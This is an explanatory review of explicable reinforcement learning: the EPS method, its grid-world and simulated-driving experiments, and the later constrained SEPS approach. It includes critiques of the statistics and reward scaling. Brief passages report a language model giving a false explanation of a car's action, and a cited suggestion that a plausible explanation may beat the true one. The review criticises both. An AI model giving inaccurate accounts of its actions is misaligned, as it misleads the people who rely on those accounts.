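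The ice-and-sand decision shows how much the scale matters. The agent switches to sand at a λ of 3.42 if u_H is half its true size, and at 1.31 if u_H is twice its true size. The observer's expectations are the same in both cases, so after normalising, λ no longer equals the number of points the agent will give up for a known amount of explicability. This trade-off may also shift during training if the average and spread change as the network learns.

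In practice, λ is therefore tuned by watching what the agent does. Gong and Zhang tuned it by hand for each task, trying values between 0 and 3 in their navigation tests. Larger values still brought behaviour closer to the observer's expectations, but a value that works well in one task may have quite a different effect in another, even if both tasks have the same engineered reward.

### The pull of random places

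Soft actor-critic also uses the policy entropy, to encourage the agent to explore and to make it more robust. The environment entropy is more unusual. It rewards the agent for taking actions with unpredictable results, which draws the agent towards the more random parts of the world.

Gong and Zhang explain that the agent's choices matter less in such places, so its run is more likely to match the observer's expectations even if its policy differs from the one she expects. This explanation fits an observer who sees only where the agent ends up. If either of two buttons sends the agent to one of four rooms at random, she can't tell from the room which button it pressed. But their derivation assumes that she also sees the actions, so an unexpected button press is penalized just as much however random its effect is.

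With an exact u_H, the environment entropy has the simpler role of offsetting the penalty for randomness that the observer expects. Suppose an action leads to four equally likely outcomes and the observer believes each has probability 1/4. Each outcome then contributes log(1/4) = −1.39 to u_H, and the environment entropy of +1.39 cancels this. Without the entropy term, the agent would avoid the action merely because each outcome is improbable, even though none would surprise the observer more than she expects.

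A rescaled u_H may not cancel the entropy. If u_H is half its correct value, the same action earns a bonus of 0.69 per step, or 1.39 points with λ = 2. This exceeds the penalty of 1 point per step in the navigation tasks, so the agent could gain points by staying in the random area. If u_H is twice its correct value, the agent loses 2.77 points per step there with the same λ and has a reason to avoid places that the observer understands well.

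The entropy can change the agent's behaviour even when u_H contains no information. If the network has learned nothing and returns zero for every step, the entropy is still 0.47 higher for sand than for ice, so an agent that always makes the same choice switches to sand once λ exceeds 7.4. The agent would seem to be respecting the observer's wishes, but it would also choose sand if she expected it to take the ice.

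In continuous tasks, the balance between the two terms also depends on the units of measurement. If a designer records a two-dimensional position in centimetres instead of metres, the probability density of every next position becomes 10,000 times smaller. This lowers u_H by 9.2 per step and raises the environment entropy by the same amount, so the exact objective does not change. But the drop in u_H cannot be learned from comparisons of equal-length segments, and normalising would remove it anyway, so only the larger entropy would remain. With λ = 2, the change of units would add about 18 points to every step, enough to make an agent delay reaching the goal in a task that ends there.

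## Four simulated navigation tasks

The approximations in EPS could all distort an agent's behavior, and only experiments can show how much. Gong and Zhang first tested the method on four simulated tasks, using synthetic raters whose false beliefs they could choose.

All four tasks take place on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent can occupy any point on it and chooses a speed and an angle for each move, to which random noise is added. It starts in the upper left corner, gains 100 points at the goal, loses 100 in the pit and loses 1 at every step. The engineered reward also depends on how much closer each move brings the agent to the goal.

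| Task | Layout | True dynamics | Rater's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit | The goal is in the upper right corner, with a pit on the way | The agent moves equally reliably everywhere | The agent moves erratically near the pit and may fall in |
| Moved pit | The pit is one cell lower, so the agent can pass it on either side | As above | As above |
| Clumsy on sand | The goal is in the lower right corner. An icy route runs along the top, with a pit at its far end, and a sandy route runs down the left | The agent moves well on ice but easily gets stuck on sand | The agent slips on ice, may fall into the pit when close to it, and copes with sand |
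| Slow on sand | As above | The agent moves well on ice and slowly on sand | As above |

The raters had false beliefs only about the dynamics. Their reward was the engineered one.

Gong and Zhang compared EPS with three other agents. One used soft actor-critic on the engineered reward and ignored the rater. Another learned from comparisons alone, with the method of Christiano and colleagues, and never received the engineered reward. The last used policy shaping, which trains a separate policy on each source and multiplies the two. The table gives the average return over 100 runs and its standard deviation:

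| Agent | Pit | Moved pit | Clumsy on sand | Slow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | 95.53 ± 1.88 | 94.07 ± 2.43 | 96.80 ± 1.16 | 92.37 ± 1.80 |
| Soft actor-critic | 97.46 ± 1.53 | 95.65 ± 1.98 | 94.47 ± 2.77 | 93.27 ± 2.03 |
| Comparisons alone | 74.51 ± 29.92 | 23.28 ± 43.71 | −50.76 ± 56.49 | 26.52 ± 49.02 |
| Policy shaping | 93.91 ± 3.55 | 95.55 ± 3.17 | −178.76 ± 63.88 | 90.11 ± 14.79 |

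### The routes EPS took

In both pit tasks, soft actor-critic took the shortest path and EPS made a detour around the pit. Gong and Zhang call these detours novel, because they matched neither the optimal route nor the one the rater expected. In both sand tasks, soft actor-critic took the ice. EPS also took the ice when the agent was clumsy on sand, against the rater's expectation. When the agent was only slow on sand, EPS took the sand route, as the rater expected.

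The rater's beliefs were the same in both sand tasks, so the difference comes from how much reward the agent loses on sand. When the agent was slow on sand, EPS earned only 0.90 points less than soft actor-critic did on the ice. With λ = 2, that loss is worthwhile if the sand raises the explicability score by more than 0.45. A clumsy agent that gets stuck may never collect its 100 points and keeps losing 1 per step. If that lowered its expected return by 50 points, the sand would have to raise the explicability score by more than 25. It might not raise the score at all, because getting stuck would surprise the rater.

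When the agent was clumsy on sand, EPS unexpectedly earned 2.33 points more than soft actor-critic, although both took the ice and only soft actor-critic was training purely for that return. The difference is about eight standard errors, so it is not due to chance in the 100 runs. Soft actor-critic's bonus for varied behaviour may have lowered its return, or its training may have ended a little short of the best policy. Either way, two trained agents on the same route can differ by more than 2 points. In the other three tasks EPS earned between 0.90 and 1.93 points less than soft actor-critic, and Gong and Zhang do not report how results varied between separate training runs. Explicability evidently reduced the return only slightly in these tasks, but the exact reduction is uncertain.

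### Why multiplying policies can fail

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues developed the method for settings where a person labels an agent's actions "right" or "wrong". They assume that the person knows the best action and that noise occasionally corrupts her labels. Her labels and the agent's own experience are then independent evidence about which action is best, so multiplying the probabilities is the correct way to combine them. If both sources give one of two actions a probability of 0.8, its combined probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

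A false belief breaks this assumption. In Gong and Zhang's example, one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.1, 0.9) and the other with (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.09 in both cases, so the combined policy is (0.5, 0.5). Both original policies can be right, because one represents what earns the most reward and the other what the rater expects. An even split would make sense if they were equally reliable sources that contradicted each other.

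The combined policy amounts to a coin toss at every step. A single toss at the start would do limited harm, since the agent would at least follow one route to its end. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) studied the same kind of product on an 8 × 8 grid. An agent that combined a policy for going left with one for going right did not commit to either direction. Combining "left" and "up" worked well, because a diagonal move serves both. The paper explains that the product overestimates the value of actions by assuming that the agent can earn both returns at once.

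In a continuous task, the compromise between two policies can be worse than choosing one of them at random. Suppose both policies are normal distributions over the agent's heading, with equal spreads. Their product is a normal distribution centred halfway between them. If one policy heads right over the ice from the upper left corner and the other heads down over the sand, their product heads diagonally into the impassable block between the two routes. Gong and Zhang report that policy shaping got stuck in this task, with an average return of −179.

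Policy shaping succeeded when the agent was slow on sand, though its results varied widely. The two routes then have almost the same value, so the agent's own policy may favor one route less strongly. If that policy gave the ice a probability of 0.6 and the sand 0.4, and the rater's policy gave them 0.1 and 0.9, the product of the two policies would choose the sand 86% of the time.

Gong and Zhang write that the tie in their example occurs whatever λ is. This is true of the plain product they tested, but they concede in their appendix that policy shaping could have a similar weight. Squaring the rater's probabilities in the example would turn the tie of (0.5, 0.5) into (0.9, 0.1) in favour of her choice. This would not repair the method, because it would still not account for the later consequences of either route. Still, Gong and Zhang tuned a weight for EPS on each task and used none for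 policy shaping, its closest competitor.

Soft actor-critic trained on the engineered reward plus the weighted surrogate would have been a more informative baseline. Gong and Zhang say they could not give soft actor-critic both signals because the formats differ, but EPS combines these same signals. Soft actor-critic already rewards policy entropy, so it would then differ from EPS mainly in lacking the environment entropy term. Without this comparison, the tests cannot show whether that term helps.

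### Why comparisons alone did badly

Gong and Zhang attribute the poor results of the agent trained on comparisons alone to sparse and delayed rewards. Reaching the goal and falling into the pit happen at most once in a run, which makes it harder to tell which steps decided the rater's answers. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and use, because the network learns to rank whole segments but the agent then relies on the network's values for single steps. A segment's lead of 2 points over another explains the rater's choice equally well whether it comes from 0.4 points at each of five steps or from 2 points at a single step.

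*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that in simulated robot tasks, the standard method learned rewards that were almost flat within a segment and missed the steps that mattered. The loss always favours a wider gap between two segments' scores, though less and less as the gap grows, so the paper overstates the problem when it argues that the loss stops pushing them apart once the preferred one scores slightly higher. But the gap per step can still be tiny, since a difference of 0.06 per step over a 50-step segment adds up to 3, enough for a predicted probability of 95%.

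In Gao and colleagues' tests with 100 comparisons, the standard method succeeded in 92.4% of attempts to open a drawer but only 1.6% of attempts to close a box. Giving more weight to steps that resembled a single expert demonstration raised the success rate with the box to 46.8%.

EPS learns its surrogate reward from the same kind of comparisons, and Gong and Zhang acknowledge that this surrogate was too uncertain to guide an agent well by itself. But the EPS agent also has an engineered reward that leads it to the goal, with extra points for progress along the way, so the surrogate only has to influence the choice of route. The agent trained on comparisons alone lacked the engineered reward, and its low returns therefore reflect missing information as well as poor credit assignment. When the agent was clumsy on sand, even a perfect fit to the rater's expectations could have sent it down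 the route where it gets stuck.

### Changing λ and removing the false belief

For the main results, Gong and Zhang used values of λ between 2.0 and 2.8, tuned separately for each task. When they raised λ from 0 to 3, the agent's route moved from the soft actor-critic route towards the one the rater expected in all four tasks. They show this with drawings of the routes, so it is unclear how much return the agent lost with each increase in λ.

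Tuning λ separately also weakens the contrast between the two sand tasks. The contrast would be strongest if, with the same λ, the agent chose ice in one task and sand in the other. A shared value may well exist, given the narrow range, but Gong and Zhang do not say which value they used in each task.

In another test, Gong and Zhang gave the raters correct beliefs about the dynamics. They report that EPS then took the same routes as soft actor-critic and earned similar returns, perhaps learning slightly faster because the raters' answers helped guide it.

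The test with unbiased raters helps identify what caused the detours around the pit. An error in the constant part of the surrogate reward can make a longer route look better even if the rater has no fear of the pit. If that error had caused the detours, they should also have appeared with unbiased raters. They did not, which suggests that the false belief caused them, provided that λ was the same in both tests.

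In all of these tests, Gong generated the raters' answers from the same human model that defined the expected behaviour, so no rater misread the question or reported what she wanted instead of what she expected. The results therefore show how EPS performs when its assumptions about people hold.

### What the explicability scores measure

Gong and Zhang report that EPS had the highest explicability score in every task. They write that they calculated the score as minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's runs and the expected ones, which cannot exceed zero. Most of the published scores are above 90. The brackets show how far each score lies below the agent's return:

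| Agent | Pit | Moved pit | Clumsy on sand | Slow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | 94.87 (0.66) | 92.10 (1.97) | 94.72 (2.08) | 92.17 (0.20) |
| Soft actor-critic | 92.57 (4.89) | 91.00 (4.65) | 91.88 (2.59) | 90.77 (2.50) |
| Comparisons alone | 73.01 (1.50) | 20.94 (2.34) | −50.79 (0.03) | 26.49 (0.03) |
| Policy shaping | 89.17 (4.74) | 90.66 (4.89) | −181.46 (2.70) | 90.11 (0.00) |

The paper's formula ends with an unspecified constant. Adding the same amount to every score could make the scores positive, but it would not make them follow the returns. When the agent was clumsy on sand, policy shaping scored 276.18 points lower than EPS on explicability and 275.56 points lower on return. The spreads are also nearly the same. For comparisons alone in that task, they are 56.44 for the score and 56.49 for the return.

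The published figures may be the return plus the true score, which is negative. The numbers in brackets would then be the divergences, where lower is better. EPS would still be more explicable than soft actor-critic in all four tasks, but comparisons alone would beat it in both sand tasks, and policy shaping would beat it when the agent was slow on sand.

However, this explanation also has a problem, because it implies a divergence of only 0.03 for comparisons alone when the agent was clumsy on sand. The average return there was −51, and a rater who believes that the agent copes with sand would hardly expect such bad runs. Gong's dissertation does not settle the matter, because its table of explicability scores contains the same numbers as its table of returns.

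It is therefore unclear how much more explicable EPS made the agent. Its biggest lead over soft actor-critic in the published scores was 2.84 points, in the task where both agents crossed the ice, and its higher return could account for 2.33 of those points. The routes are better evidence, because the EPS agent went around a pit that the rater feared and crossed sand when this lowered its return only slightly.

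## A simulated car on a slippery road

A synthetic rater has only the false beliefs that researchers give it, so Gong and Zhang tested EPS on beliefs that people hold by running a driving study with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the simulation, a self-driving car follows another car along a highway, in the same lane and at the same speed, until the car in front suddenly slows down. The self-driving car can accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. The road is slippery with sleet, so the brakes work poorly and changing lanes is better than braking.

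Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its tyres can slow it down or push it sideways at up to 8 m/s² on a dry road, but only 2 m/s² on sleet. On the dry road, the car needs roughly 39 metres to stop and 33 to change lanes. On sleet, it needs roughly 156 metres to stop but only 66 to change lanes. Someone used to dry roads may therefore think braking is nearly as good as steering, when on sleet it takes more than twice the distance.

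### Expecting the brakes to work

Availability bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an event is when examples of it come easily to mind. People mostly drive in familiar conditions, where brakes work well, so Gong and Zhang predicted that they would expect brakes to work just as well on sleet.

In the training phase, 15 people with an average age of 39 each received one dollar for a 20-minute task. One failed a check that included a clip of a collision, which left 14. They first rated the importance of four factors in driving from 1 to 5. Distance to the car in front averaged 4.57, staying in lane 3.78, average speed 3.42 and speed relative to neighbouring cars 3.28. The engineered reward was a weighted sum of these factors, with weights based on the ratings. It therefore reflected what the participants said they cared about among these four factors, but not preferences for anything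 unlisted, such as smooth driving.

The participants then watched the car brake on a normal road. Gong and Zhang told them that the day was sleety, showed them clips in which braking worked more or less well, and asked which clip matched their expectations. Twelve of the 14 chose effective braking, so most participants expected better brakes than the simulated car had. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 57% to 98%.

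It is less clear that availability bias was the reason. The participants had just watched the car brake well, so the study itself may have influenced their answers. They also could not know how slippery the simulated road was, and anyone who imagined good winter tyres could reasonably expect the car to slow down. A comparison with people who drive on ice every winter would have helped, since they should more easily remember brakes failing.

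People do pay some attention to the weather. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026) reports that users' trust in robotaxis tended to fall in bad weather. However, the user it quotes worried about what the car could detect in the rain, not about its brakes.

The cause matters because EPS assumes that the observer's belief stays the same. If the participants only lacked information, a sentence about the road might have corrected them.

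During training, participants generally preferred braking to steering. Gong and Zhang connect this with the high ratings for distance and staying in lane. It may also be a habit unrelated to sleet. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) reports that drivers in emergencies tend to brake rather than steer, even when steering would avoid the obstacle better. But according to *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025), drivers behind a car that brakes hard tend to brake at lower speeds and steer at higher ones. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) adds that they tend to swerve if they have a workable escape path.

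The main paper and its appendix describe the training phase differently:

| | Main paper | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Road condition for the comparisons | Apparently sleety | Regular |
| Choice of clips to compare | Active selection by the program | Selection by hand |
| Question | Which segment is more expected | Which behaviour the participant prefers |
| Car's dynamics | More random on sleet | Deterministic |

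The road condition matters most because, if participants judged driving on a regular road, their preference for braking may have been correct. The conflict would then have arisen only when the researchers applied these answers to a sleety road, and the study would be a test of transfer rather than of false beliefs. Gong's dissertation gives both accounts of how the clips were chosen. If the researchers chose them by hand, the study does not test whether the program can find useful questions for people.

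The last row affects the environment entropy, the part of the EPS reward that favours unpredictable places. In a deterministic simulation, this term should not influence the car's choices, so the study provides no evidence about whether it helps.

### Three cars on sleet

For the test phase, Gong and Zhang recruited 15 new people, with an average age of 38, and told them that the road was sleety. The participants watched three cars and rated each from 1 to 10, and eleven responses were valid. One car used EPS with λ = 2, another learned from the comparisons alone, and the third used soft actor-critic on the engineered reward alone. The test did not include policy shaping, the closest competitor in the navigation tasks.

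| Car | Behaviour | Return | Average rating and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS | Brakes, then moves to the other lane | 11.0 | 7.6 ± 2.4 |
| Comparisons alone | Brakes, stays in its lane and gets dangerously close to the car in front | 9.6 | 5.9 ± 2.2 |
| Engineered reward alone | Changes lanes immediately | 11.9 | 5.0 ± 2.3 |

The EPS car got the best rating, though its return was about 8% below the highest. It was also the only car that both braked and changed lanes.

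Gong and Zhang tested the ratings with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the cars' averages with the spread of ratings for each car. The result was F(2, 30) = 3.665, p = 0.037. Gong's dissertation reports 15 valid responses instead of 11, with the same averages and standard deviations. The figure of 15 is probably a mistake, because that many responses would have raised F to about 4.9.

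The test treats the 33 ratings as if they came from 33 different people, but each of the 11 participants rated all three cars. A repeated-measures analysis would have accounted for this. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) used one for a study in which 41 passengers in a virtual-reality car each experienced two styles of spoken messages. If some people rate everything generously and others harshly, a repeated-measures test can remove that variation and detect smaller differences, so ignoring the repeated ratings does not necessarily make a result look stronger than it is.

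The p-value also covers all three cars together, so it doesn't show which of them differ, and Gong and Zhang report no tests of individual pairs. Under a standard correction for comparing three groups, still treating the ratings as independent, two averages would have to differ by about 2.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The EPS car's average is 2.6 points above the reward-only car's but only 1.7 points above the comparisons-only car's, so the study provides only weak evidence that EPS improves on learning from comparisons alone.

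Even with more participants, the ratings would cover only three trained agents in one traffic situation, and training the same methods again might produce somewhat different driving. Gong and Zhang also say the comparisons-only car's return was significantly lower than the other two cars' returns, but they report neither a statistical test nor the spread of the returns.

The bigger problem is that participants rated how good the driving was. A car can get a high rating for being safe or smooth even if nobody expected its behaviour. If the ratings had depended only on expectations, the comparisons-only car should have done best, because it did what the training participants favoured. It probably lost points because people could see it getting too close to the car in front. Asking participants separately how much they expected each car's behaviour would have measured explicability directly.

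The reward-only car earned the most under a reward based on people's own priorities, yet people liked it least. Gong and Zhang take this as further evidence that the participants falsely believed braking would work. But the people who rated the cars were not the people who had set the priorities, and they had already seen the braking car come close to a collision when they gave their ratings. They may simply have disliked an abrupt lane change, and the engineered reward did not penalise abruptness.

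The simulation may also make steering look safer than it is. Gong and Zhang use a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as a pair of wheels that roll in the direction they point. The standard version leaves out sideways skidding, and they don't mention adding it for sleet. On a real icy road, a sudden swerve can make a car spin. People who distrusted the immediate lane change may therefore have been right about real roads, even though their caution counted as a bias in the simulation.

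### Following, overriding or explaining

The EPS car brakes briefly at first because people expect it to. In the earlier calculation, braking on sleet for one second before changing lanes raises the distance the car needs from 66 metres to about 85. The car would still avoid an obstacle 100 metres away, but it would hit one 70 metres away that it could have avoided by changing lanes immediately.

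Gong and Zhang answer that the agent should respect people's preferences whenever feasible and rely on the engineered reward to protect critical features such as safety. They accept that EPS will sometimes ignore what a user wants and consider this necessary. They also argue that even a perfect estimate of the user's own reward should not replace the combined reward, because the user may misunderstand the task.

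This is sensible, but a weighted sum does not guarantee it, because a large enough λ can make unsafe braking worthwhile. Hanni and colleagues later added explicit safety limits for this reason. A longer stopping distance also endangers people in other cars, who never agreed to that risk for the sake of the passenger's peace of mind.

Research on automated driving helps separate what the passenger expects from what she wants. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that a car should respond to human reasons, meaning considerations that justify an action. They asked 18 experts about a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road where crossing the centre line is illegal. The experts consistently put safety first, while their views on strict obedience to traffic rules depended on the situation.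 On sleet, the passenger presumably wants the car to brake so that it avoids a collision. Changing lanes serves that reason, even though she did not expect it.

If the car brakes first and all goes well, she may credit the brakes and rely on them the next time she drives on sleet herself. Explaining the situation could prevent this. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes how a robot can either explain itself to correct a person's model of it or change its behaviour to fit that model. It also suggests that a plausible explanation people readily accept may be better than the true one. That may be harmless when a service robot takes a detour, but a false explanation of the lane change would leave the passenger's belief about the brakes uncorrected.

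Gong and Zhang write that a real system would need to explain why it ignores a user's preferences. Gong also suggests that an agent could teach people the true dynamics through its behaviour. On a slippery road, explaining brake failure in words is safer than demonstrating it.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did odd things, such as opening the dishwasher before fetching the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. According to their fitted model, 42% of people who were not at all surprised wanted an explanation, compared with 89% of those who rated their surprise at the middle of the scale.

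Participants found explanations most useful when they gave the circumstances behind the action, rating them 4.38 out of 5 on average. Explanations that gave only the action averaged 1.53, and those that gave only the overall goal averaged 1.59. A long list of everything the robot believed averaged 3.88. By analogy, "the road is too slippery to stop in time" should be more helpful than "changing lanes". But participants judged written scenarios without time pressure, and people in a car have much less time when the car ahead brakes.

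Passengers seem to want prompt information about important events. Hamid and colleagues compared a car that spoke at every event with one that spoke at once, waited or stayed silent, depending on the event and what the passenger was doing. On a seven-point scale for interruption, the selective car had an average rating of 2.14, compared with 3.71 for the car that always spoke. Trust was practically the same for both. Both cars announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, and passengers rated this announcement the most appropriate. Some passengers took silence as a sign that the car might have missed something.

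None of these events required an evasive manoeuvre within a few seconds. For a car on sleet, the best time to explain is probably before any emergency. As it enters a slippery stretch, it could announce that braking will take longer and that it may change lanes if traffic stops. The announcement would also make the lane change less surprising, so the car could do it without braking first.

*Beyond Overt Reactions* (Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) warns that constant information can overwhelm and distract people. It defines surprise as a brief response to an event whose reason soon becomes clear, and confusion as what follows when the reason stays unclear. A passenger can see the car in front slowing down but not how little grip the tyres have, so an unexplained lane change is more likely to confuse her.

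Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated car driven by a reinforcement learning agent. A language model gives an explanation when safety prevents the car from doing what the passenger asked. The researchers judged these explanations only by reading examples, and found that the explanations added little when the car made minor adjustments. The explanations can also be inaccurate, because the language model receives a summary of the traffic but not the driving network's calculations. One explanation was that the car was speeding up to merge smoothly, although the simulated road had a single lane in each direction and nowhere to merge.

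A related difficulty is that EPS's surrogate reward combines what the passenger believes with what she wants, so the car cannot determine whether she trusts the brakes too much or just dislikes lane changes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports accurate explanations of unexpected robot behaviour, provided that the robot's models contain concepts that can be expressed in English, but a surrogate reward is only a number for each step. The car could still describe the road, but it could not determine whether this answered her objection.

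If the explanation changes her mind, the surrogate reward becomes outdated. Until she answered new comparisons, the car would keep braking first, even though she now expected it to change lanes at once.

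## Adding limits on safety and task performance

The car on the slippery road braked briefly because people expected it to, and only the weight λ determined how much danger it would accept to meet that expectation. A limit is more reliable, because the agent has to respect it however strongly people expect the dangerous behaviour. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) added such a limit to planning when the program already has both the agent's model and the human's model.

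In their example, a robot hands a box to a person sitting at a table. The most convenient spot for her is beside a cup, which the robot might tip over. If the cup is empty, this hardly matters, but if it is full, the spill could cause an electric shock. She may not notice whether the cup is full, so she expects the box in the same place either way.

### A bound on lost return

The planner accepts a policy only if

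V(s) ≥ δ · V*(s) for every state s.

V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s under the true dynamics and the engineered reward, V*(s) is the best possible return from s, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Among the policies that meet the limit, the planner searches for those with the highest return in the human's model. This measure of explicability is simpler than a divergence between runs, but it assumes that the observer is perfectly rational.

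Hanni and colleagues use a small grid with a cliff along one side to show how a designer might choose δ. The agent never slips, so its best route follows the edge and earns 94 points. The observer thinks the agent might slip and expects it to stay away from the edge. The longest sensible detour earns 90 points, so a δ of 90/94, or about 0.957, permits every sensible detour and excludes behaviour that earns much less.

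The bound uses low return as a sign of danger, which is often wrong. Suppose another route also earned 94 points but carried a 2% chance of falling off the cliff, with a penalty of 100 points. Its expected return would be about 90.1, so it would satisfy the bound just as the harmless detour does. The bound also depends on the reward for finishing. If the goal were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the two routes would earn 994 and 990, and a δ of 0.957 would allow the agent to lose more than 40 points. If the best possible return from some state were −10, a δ of 0.9 would require at least −9, which even the optimal policy could not reach.

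Finding the permitted policies is hard because there are so many possible policies. The small grid has 16 states in which the agent must choose between four actions, which makes about 4.3 billion policies. The planner first discards every action that breaks the bound even if the agent acts optimally afterwards. It then starts from the optimal policy and changes one action at a time to an equally good or worse one, abandoning each sequence of changes once the resulting policy breaks the bound.

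There may be no single best policy, because one policy can be more explicable from one state and another from a different state. The planner therefore returns the Pareto set, which consists of the permitted policies that no other permitted policy equals or beats in every state and beats in at least one. Hanni and colleagues prove that the search finds the whole set. On the small grid with δ = 0.90, it examined about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes and returned three. A greedy version, which keeps making changes that raise the return in the human's model as long as the bound holds, examined 19 policies and found one of the three in about a second.

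To handle larger problems, Hanni and colleagues grouped states and made the agent choose the same action throughout each group. In a cave with a monster and two gold coins, they sorted 2,116 states into 15 groups. The optimal agent collected both coins with the monster close behind it. The observer, who thought the agent might stumble, expected it to keep away from the monster and leave with one coin. With δ = 0.90, the planner found a longer route that let the agent collect both coins while staying farther from the monster.

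The planner also controlled a real robot that fetched a napkin for a woman at a dining table. She expected the napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water blocked the robot's arm, so the optimal plan was to leave the napkin on the far side of the vase. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove its base closer to her and placed the napkin beside the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase aside first.

According to the paper's appendix, an attempt to move the vase has a 5% chance of tipping it over in the robot's model. A looser bound on return therefore led the robot to risk the accident the bound was meant to prevent. A spill loses the robot 10 points and a delivered napkin earns it 10, so a 5% risk lowers the expected return by only about one point.

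### A floor in place of λ

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (SEPS) separates safety from return and no longer needs the human's model. It models the agent's task as a constrained Markov decision process, which adds costs and limits on them to an ordinary Markov decision process. A cost function C assigns a number to each step, such as 1 for each step spent in a dangerous area. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines a permitted policy as one whose expected discounted total of each cost stays within its limit.

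SEPS looks for the policy that satisfies

maximise E[Σ γᵗ · u_H]
subject to E[Σ γᵗ · r] ≥ d₀ and E[Σ γᵗ · Cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for every safety cost i.

Here u_H is the surrogate reward, r is the engineered reward and γ is the discount factor. The floor d₀ is the lowest acceptable return, and each dᵢ is the highest acceptable amount of one safety cost.

Hanni and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car joining a motorway to explain why both kinds of limit are needed. The car saves energy by slowing down and waiting for a large gap, but its passenger expects it to merge as fast as possible. A minimum distance to other cars would make a fast merge safe, but the car might still waste energy by accelerating and braking hard. If its return also had to stay above a minimum, the car could speed up and slow down gently until a suitable gap appeared.

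One alternative considered was to keep λ and add only the safety limits, but the agent could then still make up for poor task performance by being more explicable. A designer would also still have to tune λ by trial and error, whereas the minimum for task performance is set in reward points. For example, a designer can train an ordinary agent, see that it earns 95 points, and decide that 90 would be good enough.

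In the earlier choice between ice and sand, ice has an expected return of 9.5 and sand 6.0, but the observer finds sand more explicable. With a floor of 8 on expected return, an agent that maximises explicability takes the sand on about 43% of its runs, the most the floor allows. Doubling every value of u_H would not change this percentage, but it would change the λ at which an EPS agent switches to sand.

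The floor also limits the damage from an error in the constant that comparisons cannot determine. If u_H is 1 point too high at every step, the agent can still gain by wandering. But if each step lowers the task score by 1 point and the direct route scores 95, a floor of 90 limits the agent to about five extra steps.

However, a floor gives the agent no reason to preserve return above it. If sand were only slightly more explicable than ice, the agent would still take the sand on 43% of its runs and give up 1.5 points of return for a tiny gain in explicability. With a fixed λ, the agent gives up return only when the gain in explicability is large enough. A designer who sets a low floor as a precaution may therefore get an agent that performs the task badly and is barely more explicable.

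### What the entropy terms did

SEPS also drops the two entropy terms from the EPS reward. Hanni and colleagues argue that combining them with u_H would require additional weights, which would again be hard to set. They acknowledge that the agent then concentrates on the most expected behaviour it can produce instead of trying to match the whole range of behaviour the observer expects.

In the earlier example, the observer expects the delivery robot to take the left corridor on six days out of ten. Without the entropies, always going left still scores −0.51, but dividing the trips as the observer expects now scores 0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.4 · log 0.4, or −0.67, instead of 0. SEPS would therefore always send the robot left, while EPS with a large λ would divide the trips. This is probably a small loss, since few people would mind a robot that always does what they consider most likely.

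Losing the environment entropy term may matter more, because the agent is now penalized even for randomness that the observer expects. But removing the term also prevents the agent from earning reward by staying where the environment is random, and a change of units can no longer add a large bonus to every step.

### Improving the policy in small steps

SEPS finds the policy with constrained policy optimization, a method from Achiam and colleagues. The agent runs its current policy, uses the results to estimate how small changes would affect its reward and costs, and then updates the policy. These estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the current one, so each update must stay within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current policy does not exceed a small limit.

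Even inside the trust region, an exact calculation would be too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters. The method therefore treats the objective and the limits as straight lines. If x is the change in the network's parameters, the update solves

maximise gᵀx
subject to cᵢ + bᵢᵀx ≤ 0 for every limit i, and ½ xᵀHx ≤ ε.

The gradient g measures how each parameter affects explicability, and bᵢ measures how each parameter affects the quantity under limit i. cᵢ is the amount by which the current policy exceeds that limit, so it is negative when the policy is below the limit. For the floor, c is the required return minus the actual return. The matrix H converts changes in parameters into changes in behaviour, and ε is the size of the trust region.

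Achiam and colleagues give a direct formula for a single limit. Hanni and colleagues extend it to two, the floor on return and one safety cost. The solution depends on which limits bind, meaning which ones stop the agent from taking a more explicable step:

- If neither binds, the agent takes the most explicable step that the trust region allows.
- If only the floor binds, it changes direction so that its return does not fall below d₀.
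- If only the safety limit binds, it changes direction so that its safety cost does not rise above d₁.
- If both bind, it takes the most explicable step that satisfies the two limits together.

In a made-up example, a policy has two parameters, x₁ and x₂, and a trust region limits each step to length 1. Raising x₁ by 1 increases explicability by 1, so without other limits the agent takes the step (1, 0). If the safety cost rises by 0.8 per unit increase in x₁ and 0.6 per unit increase in x₂, and can rise by only 0.2 before it reaches its limit, the best step becomes (0.75, −0.66), which reduces the gain in explicability by a quarter. If lowering x₂ by 1 also lowers return by 0.8 points, and return is only 0.3 points above its floor, this step would take return below the floor. The best step within both limits is (0.53, −0.375), which increases explicability by 0.53.

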